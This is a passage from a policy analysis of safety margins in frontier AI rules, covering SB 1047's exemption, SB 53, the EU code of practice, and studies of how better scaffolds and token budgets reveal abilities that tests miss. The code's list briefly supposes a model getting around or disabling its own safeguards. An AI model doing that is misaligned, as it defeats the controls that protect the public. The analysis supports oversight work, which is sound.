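At first the developer would judge, but it had to take account of "covered guidance". On 8 April this included guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and from the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that the bill would have created. It also included other developers' practices, formal standards, and practices that experts in universities and non-profits generally recognised. Eight days later the California Legislature cut the last two from the list. Unless NIST or the new office issued guidance on margins, the main benchmark would have been what developers of comparable models did. Anthropic's 6x buffer would have been an obvious reference point, but the company dropped it in October 2024, and a legal margin based on industry practice shrinks when developers reduce their own margins.

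A developer that claimed the exemption before training would have had to send the new office a certificate, signed under penalty of perjury, explaining the basis for its conclusion. Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so an honest underestimate of a model's ability would not have been a crime. A developer that certified a comfortable margin when its own tests showed otherwise would have risked prosecution.

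Under the bill, a developer that made a good-faith error also remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the ordinary duties. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, relying on an unreasonable determination did not relieve a developer of those duties.

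The 30-day limit suited predictions made before training, because tests on the finished model could quickly prove them wrong. It was much less useful for later capability gains. If a better scaffold appeared months after release, the developer could no longer use the good-faith rule, and its legal position would probably have depended on whether its original estimate was reasonable.

### From "reasonably exclude" to "reasonable assurance"

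An amendment on 16 April renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption". The test stayed the same, but "shall" became "may", so a developer could skip deciding whether its model qualified and accept the full set of duties. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May with the "reasonably exclude" wording still in place.

The California Legislature went further on 5 June, asking for "reasonable assurance" that a model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to one, with the same margin and allowance for modifications. It also added a definition under which reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

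The change in wording matters more than it seems to, because under the old wording a strict court could have found that no developer qualified. If Barnett and Thiergart are right about the limits of testing, no developer could have excluded the possibility of a hidden ability. Reasonable assurance requires a well-supported estimate, which testing can provide. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a policy tracker's account of the amendments, describes the new wording as one of several changes that narrowed the bill.

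The June text also changed the comparison in the definition of hazardous capability. A harm now counted only if it would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model that did not qualify for the exemption. If an exempt model gave a would-be attacker nearly as much help, a new model's help no longer counted as hazardous. Together with the shortcut for models no more capable than an exempt one, this change meant that if a company wrongly exempted a dangerous model, its rivals could use that model to exempt their own. The bill did not make clear what would happen to the rivals' exemptions if a court later struck down the first one.

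### Why an Assembly committee removed the exemption

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up the bill on 18 June. Its analysis for the hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), described the exemption as a way for developers to "self-certify" that their models were harmless, and gave two reasons for abolishing it.

One reason was that developers had to make the assessment before the model existed. The committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and called this a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer had to train a model to find out whether it qualified and could not train it until it had qualified. But the bill let a developer without an exemption train its model as long as it had the security measures, the shutdown capability and the protocol in place. The developer could then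 test the finished model and claim the exemption. The comparison route required no tests on the new model. The Chamber's complaint was only partly fair, since a company building the most capable model in the world had nothing to compare it with and had to put all these safeguards in place first.

The committee's other reason, one of principle, was that the bill assumed models above a certain amount of training compute were inherently risky, so it made "little sense to fully exempt a subset of these models". But in the same analysis the committee acknowledged that models trained with 10²⁶ operations "may end up being completely harmless", and that testing them rigorously might make no sense in five years. Its remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division adjust the compute threshold from 2027. That would remove weak models from the bill only in bulk and after a delay, whereas the exemption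 could have released a single model as soon as its developer had shown it was harmless.

The supporter who had proposed limits on later modifications regretted the exemption's removal. He expected the next models above 10²⁶ operations to have no hazardous capabilities, so the exemption would have applied to most of the first covered models. Perhaps three companies would have had to make their case from scratch, and the developers behind them could have relied on the comparison. Without the exemption, he wrote, compliance would cost more with no safety benefit that he could see, and developers behind the frontier would suffer most. He still thought the bill was probably worth passing, because a developer could cite a model's limited capabilities in its risk assessment.

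His complaint shows that the margin had been the condition for an exemption. A developer that could show enough distance from the red line avoided the expensive duties. Once the exemption was gone, developers had the same basic duties whether their models were far below the red line or just under it, so they had less reason to measure the distance.

The committee had a good argument against the exemption but made little use of it. The exemption removed nearly every protection at once, based on the developer's own estimate. Under the June text, even the theft of an exempt model did not count as a safety incident. If the estimate had been wrong, the model would have had no protocol, no required safeguards and no required protection against theft. A narrower amendment could have kept the cheap duties for every covered model, such as securing the parameters and reporting incidents, and exempted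 models with a proven margin only from the costly ones. That would have addressed the committee's concern and kept most of the savings for weaker models.

### What remained in the final bill

The legislature weakened the bill again in August. According to Tech Policy Press, the changes included replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", making penalties for perjury civil instead of criminal, and dropping the proposed Frontier Model Division. The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.

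| Text | What a developer had to show | Margin wording | Relief for weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March to 8 April | it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability or coming close to one | "reasonable margin for safety" | yes; every developer had to consider whether it qualified |
| 16 April | the same | the same | yes, and claiming it was optional |
| 5 June | "reasonable assurance" of the same | the same | yes |
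| 18 June (committee) | reasonable assurance of no unreasonable risk of critical harm | none | none |
| August (final) | reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk of critical harm | none | none |

The California Legislature's final text required developers of covered models to have security measures, a shutdown capability and a published protocol before training began. Before release, a developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year.

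The protocol still had to describe how the tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, so a developer had to consider later capability gains, but the bill no longer required test results to leave room for them.

The standard had also changed from what a model could do to how much risk it posed. The testing procedure was to take safeguards into account "as appropriate", so a very capable model with strong safeguards could be acceptable. The term "unreasonable risk" does not set a line from which to measure a margin.

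A court might still have considered margins when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, by comparing its protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. If most of those companies allowed for capability gains after testing, a developer that allowed for none would have looked careless. Courts could then have enforced margins as an industry custom, though usually only after something had gone wrong. Penalties for a first violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, which is at least $10 million for a model above the bill's $100 million cost threshold.

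### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls SB 1047 the stricter version. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. Civil penalties can reach $1 million, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker.

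California's law bears on margins through a disclosure duty. The law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), explains that a framework must set out how the developer "defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk". The duty does not itself specify where to put a threshold or how far below it to stop, so a company could meet it by explaining a method that includes no margin.

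Anthropic's first policy and its current one both describe how the company approaches thresholds, although the first had a 6x buffer and the current one has no numerical buffer. Publication helps outsiders notice such a change and ask why. But a disclosure law can also discourage precise promises, because a company that wants to avoid embarrassment has a reason to publish a standard that outsiders cannot check instead of a number or deadline that they can.

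A margin could still enter through another disclosure that Orrick lists, since a framework must also explain how the developer incorporates national, international and industry standards. If a standards body agreed on a method for setting margins, the existing statute would require California's developers to say publicly what they had done about it, even if they had not adopted it.

New York's RAISE Act also applies only to large developers of frontier models, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, which groups it with SB 1047 and a July 2025 draft of SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the legal news service Mondaq reported in April 2026.

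A law that selects companies by size can cover a large developer's harmless models along with its dangerous ones. This does little damage under SB 53, because describing a testing method takes far less work than building safeguards for a model that doesn't need them. A state that later required such safeguards would face the problem SB 1047's drafters tried to solve with the exemption, and would need some way to excuse models clearly far below the red line.

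## What does the EU code of practice require?

The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models requires developers to incorporate a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and to describe that margin to a regulator. California's legislature removed a similar requirement from SB 1047. The EU code is voluntary, and its only requirement for the margin's size is that it be "appropriate".

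### From the AI Act to a voluntary code

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 1047. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55(1) requires developers to evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the models against digital and physical attack. CSET finds the Act vague about how developers should do this.

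Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the code over nine months, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The rules on margins are in the safety and security chapter, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, hosts a copy online as *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act.

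According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that signs the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether the developer keeps to it. A developer that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the duties that chapter covers. CSET calls the benefit a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume developers who follow the code are obeying the law. The Commission's wording is weaker, and according to the preamble to the March 2025 draft, adherence was not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

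Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta announced that it would not. The Act still applies to Meta's most advanced models, so Meta must show in some other way that it manages their risks.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for its own tests, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), describes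 "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice and reserves its other powers for cases the talks do not settle. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

### Tiers, and a margin below them

Measure 4.1 of the chapter, which contains the margin, requires a signatory to define "systemic risk tiers" in its safety framework. It must do this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

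Signatories must define each tier by what a model can do, though they may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. Each tier must also be measurable. For each risk, at least one tier must lie beyond the model's current ability, so a signatory whose model passes the highest tier has to write a new one. The rule does not specify how far ahead the next tier should be, so it could be just out of reach or several years away.

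The signatory then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- changes in the sources of risk, such as gains in capability after the assessment;
- weaknesses in the assessment itself, such as poor elicitation, or a poor record of accuracy in similar assessments;
- safeguards that people, or the model itself, might get around or disable.

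The reference to past accuracy is the most useful detail in the list because it ties the margin to evidence. Suppose the company that built the invented hacking model had tested two earlier models, which scored 20% and 28% before release and later reached 38% and 45% with better scaffolds. The company's tests would have fallen short by 18 and 17 points, so a proposed margin of 10 points for the new model would be smaller than both past errors.

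The code's margin allows for safeguards failing, so the word has a wider meaning here than in Anthropic's first policy, where it was a distance between two levels of capability. The code requires the risk to be acceptable, and safeguards can make it acceptable even when a model has passed a tier. Anthropic relied on safeguards in this way when it released Claude Opus 4. Once a model has passed a tier, the distance between its score and the tier no longer matters, and the margin has to come from safeguards stronger than the expected attacks.

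These allowances have no common unit. A company might measure later gains in percentage points and the risk of a safeguard failing as a probability. The code also lets signatories describe a risk in words, such as "moderate". A company can leave a margin on such a scale by treating every risk as one step worse than its estimate, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether one step is enough.

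The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" means what developers of these models accept as best, so the standard for margins depends partly on what the industry does, as under SB 1047. A company could also cite the word "necessary" to argue against a very wide margin. But the chapter's recitals (its statements of principle) cite the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess.

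Measure 4.1 does not set a separate margin for open-weight models, but an appendix lists how a developer releases a model and how easily others can remove its safeguards among the sources of risk. A signatory that publishes a model's parameters should therefore leave a wider margin than one that keeps them on its own servers.

### What happens when the margin runs out

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if the model's risks are acceptable after allowing for the safety margin. Otherwise it must take the necessary steps, which can include withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and then add safeguards and assess the risks again. The same duties apply if the signatory can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. This is a second, forward-looking margin, and the code gives no number for "soon" either.

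A signatory must also estimate, as a range of dates or a probability distribution, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The AI Office can compare that forecast with the margin. A company that expects to cross its cyberattack tier within three months, yet claims that its current model is comfortably below it, would need to explain how both can be true.

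Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to write a report for the AI Office before a model goes on the market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated", and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For the invented model, one such condition might be a public scaffold that raises test scores by more than 15 points. If the company is acting in good faith, the AI Office may accept the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if an interim report contains the justification, so the details of the margin are still due before the model goes on the market.

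Measure 7.6 also requires signatories to update the justification when one of the named conditions occurs, when the model gains tools or more computing power per answer, or when better testing methods appear. For its most capable models, a signatory must send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or the signatory will release a stronger one in less than a month. The European rule applies for as long as the model is on the market, unlike SB 1047's 30-day correction period.

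The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risk, and may remove sensitive material. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on outside scrutiny. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires publication but no safety margin.

### Relief for models no riskier than an older one

The code limits over-inclusion through "similarly safe or safer models", a status that a signatory can claim separately for each risk.

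It first needs a "safe reference model", which can be any model that was on the market before the chapter's publication, or one that has since been through the full assessment, with its risks found acceptable and a report sent to the AI Office. The signatory must know the reference model well. The code assumes this for the signatory's own models, but for other models the signatory must have all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. There must also be no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

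The signatory must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and must not know of any difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.

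The comparison with a reference model has its own margin, which must be "sufficiently wide" to cover measurement error and gaps in what the signatory knows. For example, if a new model scores 35% and the reference model 38% on separate sets of 400 questions, the 95% interval for the difference is about 6.7 points either way, so the new model could be almost 4 points stronger. Giving both models the same questions would usually narrow the interval.

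If a model qualifies, the signatory does not have to have it tested by independent outside evaluators or give them access to it after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly reports and the public summary. The signatory must still identify risks, keep safeguards in place and report to the AI Office. This is close to the narrower amendment that California's committee could have made. The code also exempts a model from its security duties if a more capable open-weight model already exists, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

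The European rule deals with a wrongly approved reference model better than SB 1047 would have. If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or accept the full duties for every model that relied on it. Because a signatory needs the reference model's parameters, it cannot easily use a rival's wrongly approved model to avoid those duties.

The code's relief for models comparable to earlier ones has two weaknesses. First, models from before July 2025 can serve as references without having gone through the code's assessment. They include Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under precautionary safeguards in May 2025, though a successor with equal scores would need safeguards at least as good to qualify. Second, a new company has no earlier models to compare with, so the relief goes mostly to established developers.

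### How signatories describe their margins

The published frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI still do not specify how wide their safety margins are. The reports these companies send to the AI Office may contain figures, but the code does not require the companies to publish them.

The November 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template showing how a company might word its framework, says that the margin for each risk will account for the code's three kinds of uncertainty and that margins will be "appropriate for each systemic risk". This wording is almost a copy of Measure 4.1 and gives no number or method for setting the margins. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the code and does not represent its own recommendations. A company that adopted this wording would closely follow the code's text, but an auditor could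 not tell from it how wide the company's margins are.

The template lists specific limitations of safeguards that should inform the margin. Users can rephrase a harmful request to look innocent, or split it into harmless pieces and give them to several models. Monitoring may catch an attacker only after the damage is done.

It also defines the tiers concretely. A model reaches the first cyberattack tier when it can solve, half the time, challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Because the tier is measured in hours, a company could easily state its margin in hours too, for example by setting an alert at two hours. If the length of the tasks that models could solve doubled every four months, the alert would come eight months before the tier. A new scaffold that doubled the length at once would cut that warning to four months.

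METR's biological tier already includes some caution. The template presumes that a model has reached the tier if it performs about as well on stand-in tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had adopted safeguards as a precaution. METR therefore set the tier at the point where companies could no longer rule out the danger. A company that added a margin below this tier would be cautious twice, much as SB 1047's overlapping clauses would have required.

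### What could a regulator call a breach?

A signatory can fail to meet the margin clause in several ways, some much easier to prove than others.

| What the signatory does | Measure | What the AI Office would need |
|---|---|---|
| Sets no tier above its model's present ability | 4.1 | the framework and the test results |
| Leaves the margin out of its report | 7.2 | the report |
| Ignores later gains, its testing record or failing safeguards | 4.1 | a sufficiently detailed report |
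| Releases a model after finding its risks unacceptable | 4.2 | internal records |
| Learns of a much better scaffold and does not update its report | 7.6 | evidence of what it knew and when |
| Leaves a margin that is too small | 4.1 | expert evidence on what was appropriate |

The failures that are easy to prove are missing documents and missing steps. To obtain records, the AI Office can rely on Measure 10.1, under which signatories keep track of their key decisions and provide the information on request.

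An undersized margin is harder to prove, but it can be done. The AI Office receives reports from all the signatories, so it can notice when one company allows 3 points for later scaffolds and others with similar tests allow 15. It can compare a company's forecasts with what happened to its earlier models. It can also test the model, with advice from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If its testers raised the invented model's score from 35% to 62%, they would have shown that a 20-point margin had failed. The company could still reply that the margin was reasonable given what it knew at the time. But it would have to update its report and act on the new result, so the finding would protect the public even without a fine. The code's separate duty to match the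 elicitation skills of realistic misusers would probably give the regulator a stronger case than the word "appropriate".

A company can also satisfy the clause by raising the tier. If it moves the tier from 60% to 80%, it can keep a 20-point margin and release a model that scores 60%. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, notes in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that companies still decide which risks are acceptable. He contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator allows fewer than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. He grants that regulators would struggle to set such figures for every AI risk today, but thinks future rules should work towards them. Without such a figure, a regulator has no independent point from which to measure a margin.

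CSET is more reassured by the requirement to define tiers in advance. It thinks this prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release, but that overstates the protection. Measure 1.3 allows a signatory to update its framework if it explains the reasons in a changelog, and doesn't require the tiers to stay fixed for any period before a release. The AI Office would receive the new version within five business days of its approval and could object, but only on the ground that the company had failed to justify the new tier, which is again a matter of expert judgement.

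Papadatos also doubts that fines of 3% would deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. Withdrawing a model from the EU market would be a heavier penalty, but the AI Office would probably need strong evidence to do this. A dispute over whether a safety margin should have been 15 points instead of 10 is unlikely to be enough.

### The drafters' assumptions

The margin clause fits the small group of companies the drafters had in mind. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) assumed that only a few models and developers would fall under the systemic-risk rules. In a statement accompanying the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, said they had drafted it for about 5 to 15 providers.

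They warned that the compute threshold may not keep the group that small, since by some estimates hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, let developers contest the presumption quickly, consider measures other than compute, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Otherwise, the code would apply to companies that have no past test results from which to estimate a margin, and often no reference model of their own.

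The final text is also leaner than the March draft, with ten commitments for these developers instead of sixteen. The draft took account of "safe originator models", a term that suggests a parent model from which others are derived, whereas the final rule accepts any reference model that the developer knows well enough. More important for margins, the March draft contained no key performance indicators, and the chairs told readers not to expect any in the final version. Such indicators would have been the natural place to set a minimum margin. The chairs chose to sharpen the reporting duties instead, and Measure 7.2 similarly calls for each company to disclose its margin without prescribing one.

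One argument for that choice is that thresholds change quickly. Anthropic dropped its 6x buffer after thirteen months, and between August and November 2025 METR raised the template's tier for automated AI research from projects that take an expert eight hours to projects that take 40. The chairs recommended reviewing the code about every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases and continuing guidance from the AI Office in between, so a number in the code could easily have been wrong for most of a review period. The AI Office can supply a number without waiting for a review, because signatories accept that its guidance on the Act governs how they read the chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the code itself is a stopgap until Europe has harmonised standards for these models.

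## How large are the gains that tests miss?

The EU code tells developers to consider how accurate their past assessments were when they set a margin. Published measurements of how much a better set-up improves a model's results vary widely. In some experiments it added nothing to the model's score, and in one it raised the score from 17.5% to 98%. On hacking tests, giving leading models twenty times as much computing per task lengthened the jobs they could reliably finish from about two hours of skilled human work to about 14 hours. Most of the measurements concern harmless tasks. Nearly all compare two set-ups at around the same date, and few follow a released model over time.

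### Gains in units of training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares techniques that improve a model after its main training run, such as teaching it to use a web browser or showing it solved examples. Researchers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, so the paper converts the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computation C reaches some score with a technique, and would have needed computation C′ to reach the same score without it, the gain is C′/C.

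In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a copy of the model, fine-tuned to judge solutions, picked the best one. The small model outscored a model with 175 billion parameters that didn't use this technique. Training the larger model took about 26 times as much computation, so the technique was worth at least a 26-fold increase in training computation. The fine-tuning took about 0.05% as much computation as the original training.

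Most of the surveyed techniques were worth more than 5x, and some more than 20x. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Some techniques made a model much more expensive to run (the judge multiplied the cost of each answer by about 200), but that matters little to someone who needs only a few answers. Asking a model to reason step by step required no training and was worth more than 9x on many benchmarks, which by itself would have used up Anthropic's 6x buffer.

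These figures are uncertain. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took scores from other researchers' papers, so many of their figures are only lower bounds. For some point estimates, they assumed that a score rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If a model with R times the compute scores s points higher, then a technique that adds g points is equivalent to multiplying training compute by R^(g/s). On one maths benchmark, 200 times the compute added 20 points and a better way of training the judge added 8, so the better judge was equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute.

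The formula becomes unreliable when a technique raises the score by more than the gap between the two models' scores. In one case, the models were ten times apart in compute and 15 points apart in score, and the technique added 39 points, so the formula gives about 400x. It gave 1,200,000x on one benchmark for cleaner training data combined with a majority vote among many answers. Davidson and colleagues noted that some of these estimates seemed implausibly high.

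A compute-equivalent gain also applies only to the benchmark used to measure it. Training a model on examples of people following instructions, and then on human preferences, was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold on instruction-following tests, but it brought no gain on many other language benchmarks. More training compute tends to improve a model across benchmarks.

Besides, testers in 2026 already know these techniques. The figures measure what someone testing a model in 2020 or 2021 would have missed. They apply to a current test only if the tester leaves out a well-known technique, as Anthropic did in some of its 2024 tests.

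### What the developer adds and what testers add

METR (2024) tried to measure the gains directly by running successive versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks with the same simple scaffold. The tasks were fairly easy, ranging from repairing a server to answering hard science questions with the help of the web. The model straight from its main training run solved 5%. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training to follow instructions, solved 30%. METR gives the difference as 26 points, calculated from unrounded scores.

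METR's staff then tried to raise that June version's score. They added tools for browsing and editing files, rewrote the instructions, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose 8 points to 38%, but both scores had an uncertainty of 6 points either way, and the gain was not statistically significant.

The 26-point gain from OpenAI's further training was about as large as METR's gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues, relying on outside estimates, put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's. By their formula, OpenAI's further training was equivalent to about a 10x increase in training compute, and METR's own work to about a 2x increase. This crude conversion suggests that testers miss much less when they start from a properly finished model than from a raw one.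 The difference matters most for tests in the middle of a training run, such as those Anthropic promised in 2023. A developer that tested a raw model could measure a score of 5% when further training could easily have raised it to 30%.

METR thought its numbers could be too high or too low. It had picked tasks of a suitable difficulty, sometimes after checking that a similar model could solve a few of them, which exaggerates the differences between models. It had also spent only a day or two getting the raw model to perform well. On the other hand, it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, without access to the parameters, and its tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, where developers may have left more room for easy improvement.

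METR's later work supports the view that a second competent scaffold adds little. In February, METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. It compared them on the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data to see how far luck could explain a difference. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither scaffold had a clear advantage. GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its estimated time horizon.

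This seems to contradict Bjarnason and colleagues' result for Devstral-2, which did far better with the scaffold that had fewer features. Its weaker score with the other scaffold may come from a poor match between scaffold and model. METR saw something similar in 2024, when two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than its own basic one with the same model.

Developers don't always match METR's standard when they test their own models. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a critical review on an online forum, finds that the improvement from Claude Sonnet 3.6 to 3.7 was tiny compared with the gap between Anthropic's elicitation and METR's. It also criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for giving models only one attempt at each AI research task.

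### When the set-up holds the model back

The largest recent gains on a fixed model were on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. A model has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses a plain scaffold so that it can compare models from different companies.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, then its newest model, had scored so low on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced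 the deletions with summaries, as it does in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize now publishes results with both a plain scaffold and a more capable one. In September, it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the new model's best score was 62.7% with the plain scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features. The gap was widest at the second-lowest of six reasoning settings, where Astra scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The better scaffold was also cheaper at every setting. At the highest setting, it cost about $17,300, compared with $26,100 for the plain scaffold, so a tester using the plain scaffold would have spent more and underestimated the model's ability.

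The 62.7% score is fair for comparing companies, but it would have been badly misleading in a safety test, since anyone using OpenAI's ordinary service can turn on the memory features. OpenAI says this was not the first surprisingly low public score it had traced to a scaffold that discarded the model's reasoning.

OpenAI had a reason to look for the fault because the low score was embarrassing. A low score on a test of how well a model can help with weapons is good news for its developer, and nobody there has a commercial reason to find out why it is low. Mistakes of this kind therefore probably go unnoticed for longer in dangerous-capability tests than in public benchmarks.

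The ARC case and METR's results together suggest that a better set-up adds most when the old one left out something the model needed, such as its memory or its usual training, and much less when the old one already worked. This is encouraging because testers can check for known handicaps, but they often recognise a handicap only after somebody has removed it.

### Larger computing budgets

Testers usually limit a model's computing on each task by capping the tokens, or fragments of words, that it may read and write. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, and the security company Irregular ran hacking tests with much higher caps. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models from November 2025 onward could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Models could solve about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the cap rose from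 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the cap added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

An attempt at the 50-million cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which a criminal could easily afford. Testing is expensive because testers run many tasks many times.

In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a capability threshold. AISI warns that it ran too few attempts in its actual tests to estimate success rates precisely.

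McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the work to other fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks with one shared scaffold. They made ten attempts at every task, and in half of them the model learned after each answer whether it was right. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual published budget. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold steps in the budget, a rough calculation that assumes steady growth from step to step.

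| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
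| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench showed little gain, but its usual budget was already large and the increase was small. All six models were still improving at the cap. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The measured gain on a software benchmark can therefore be about 25% or almost nothing, depending on the starting budget.

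The gains also varied widely between models. The average gain on FrontierMath was 11.7 points, plus or minus 11.0, on only 12 problems, which amounts to between one and two extra problems solved.

McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on AISI's own hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. The tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI translated the scores into an 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. When the token cap was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to four hours, and the leading models' horizon rose from about two hours to 14.

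Going from two hours to 14 is a sevenfold gain, or nearly three doublings. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a test capped at 2.5 million tokens would understate the leading models' ability by about 13 months of progress. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, though, because AISI said in May that the longest task in the suite was 12 hours long. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, it had to extrapolate.

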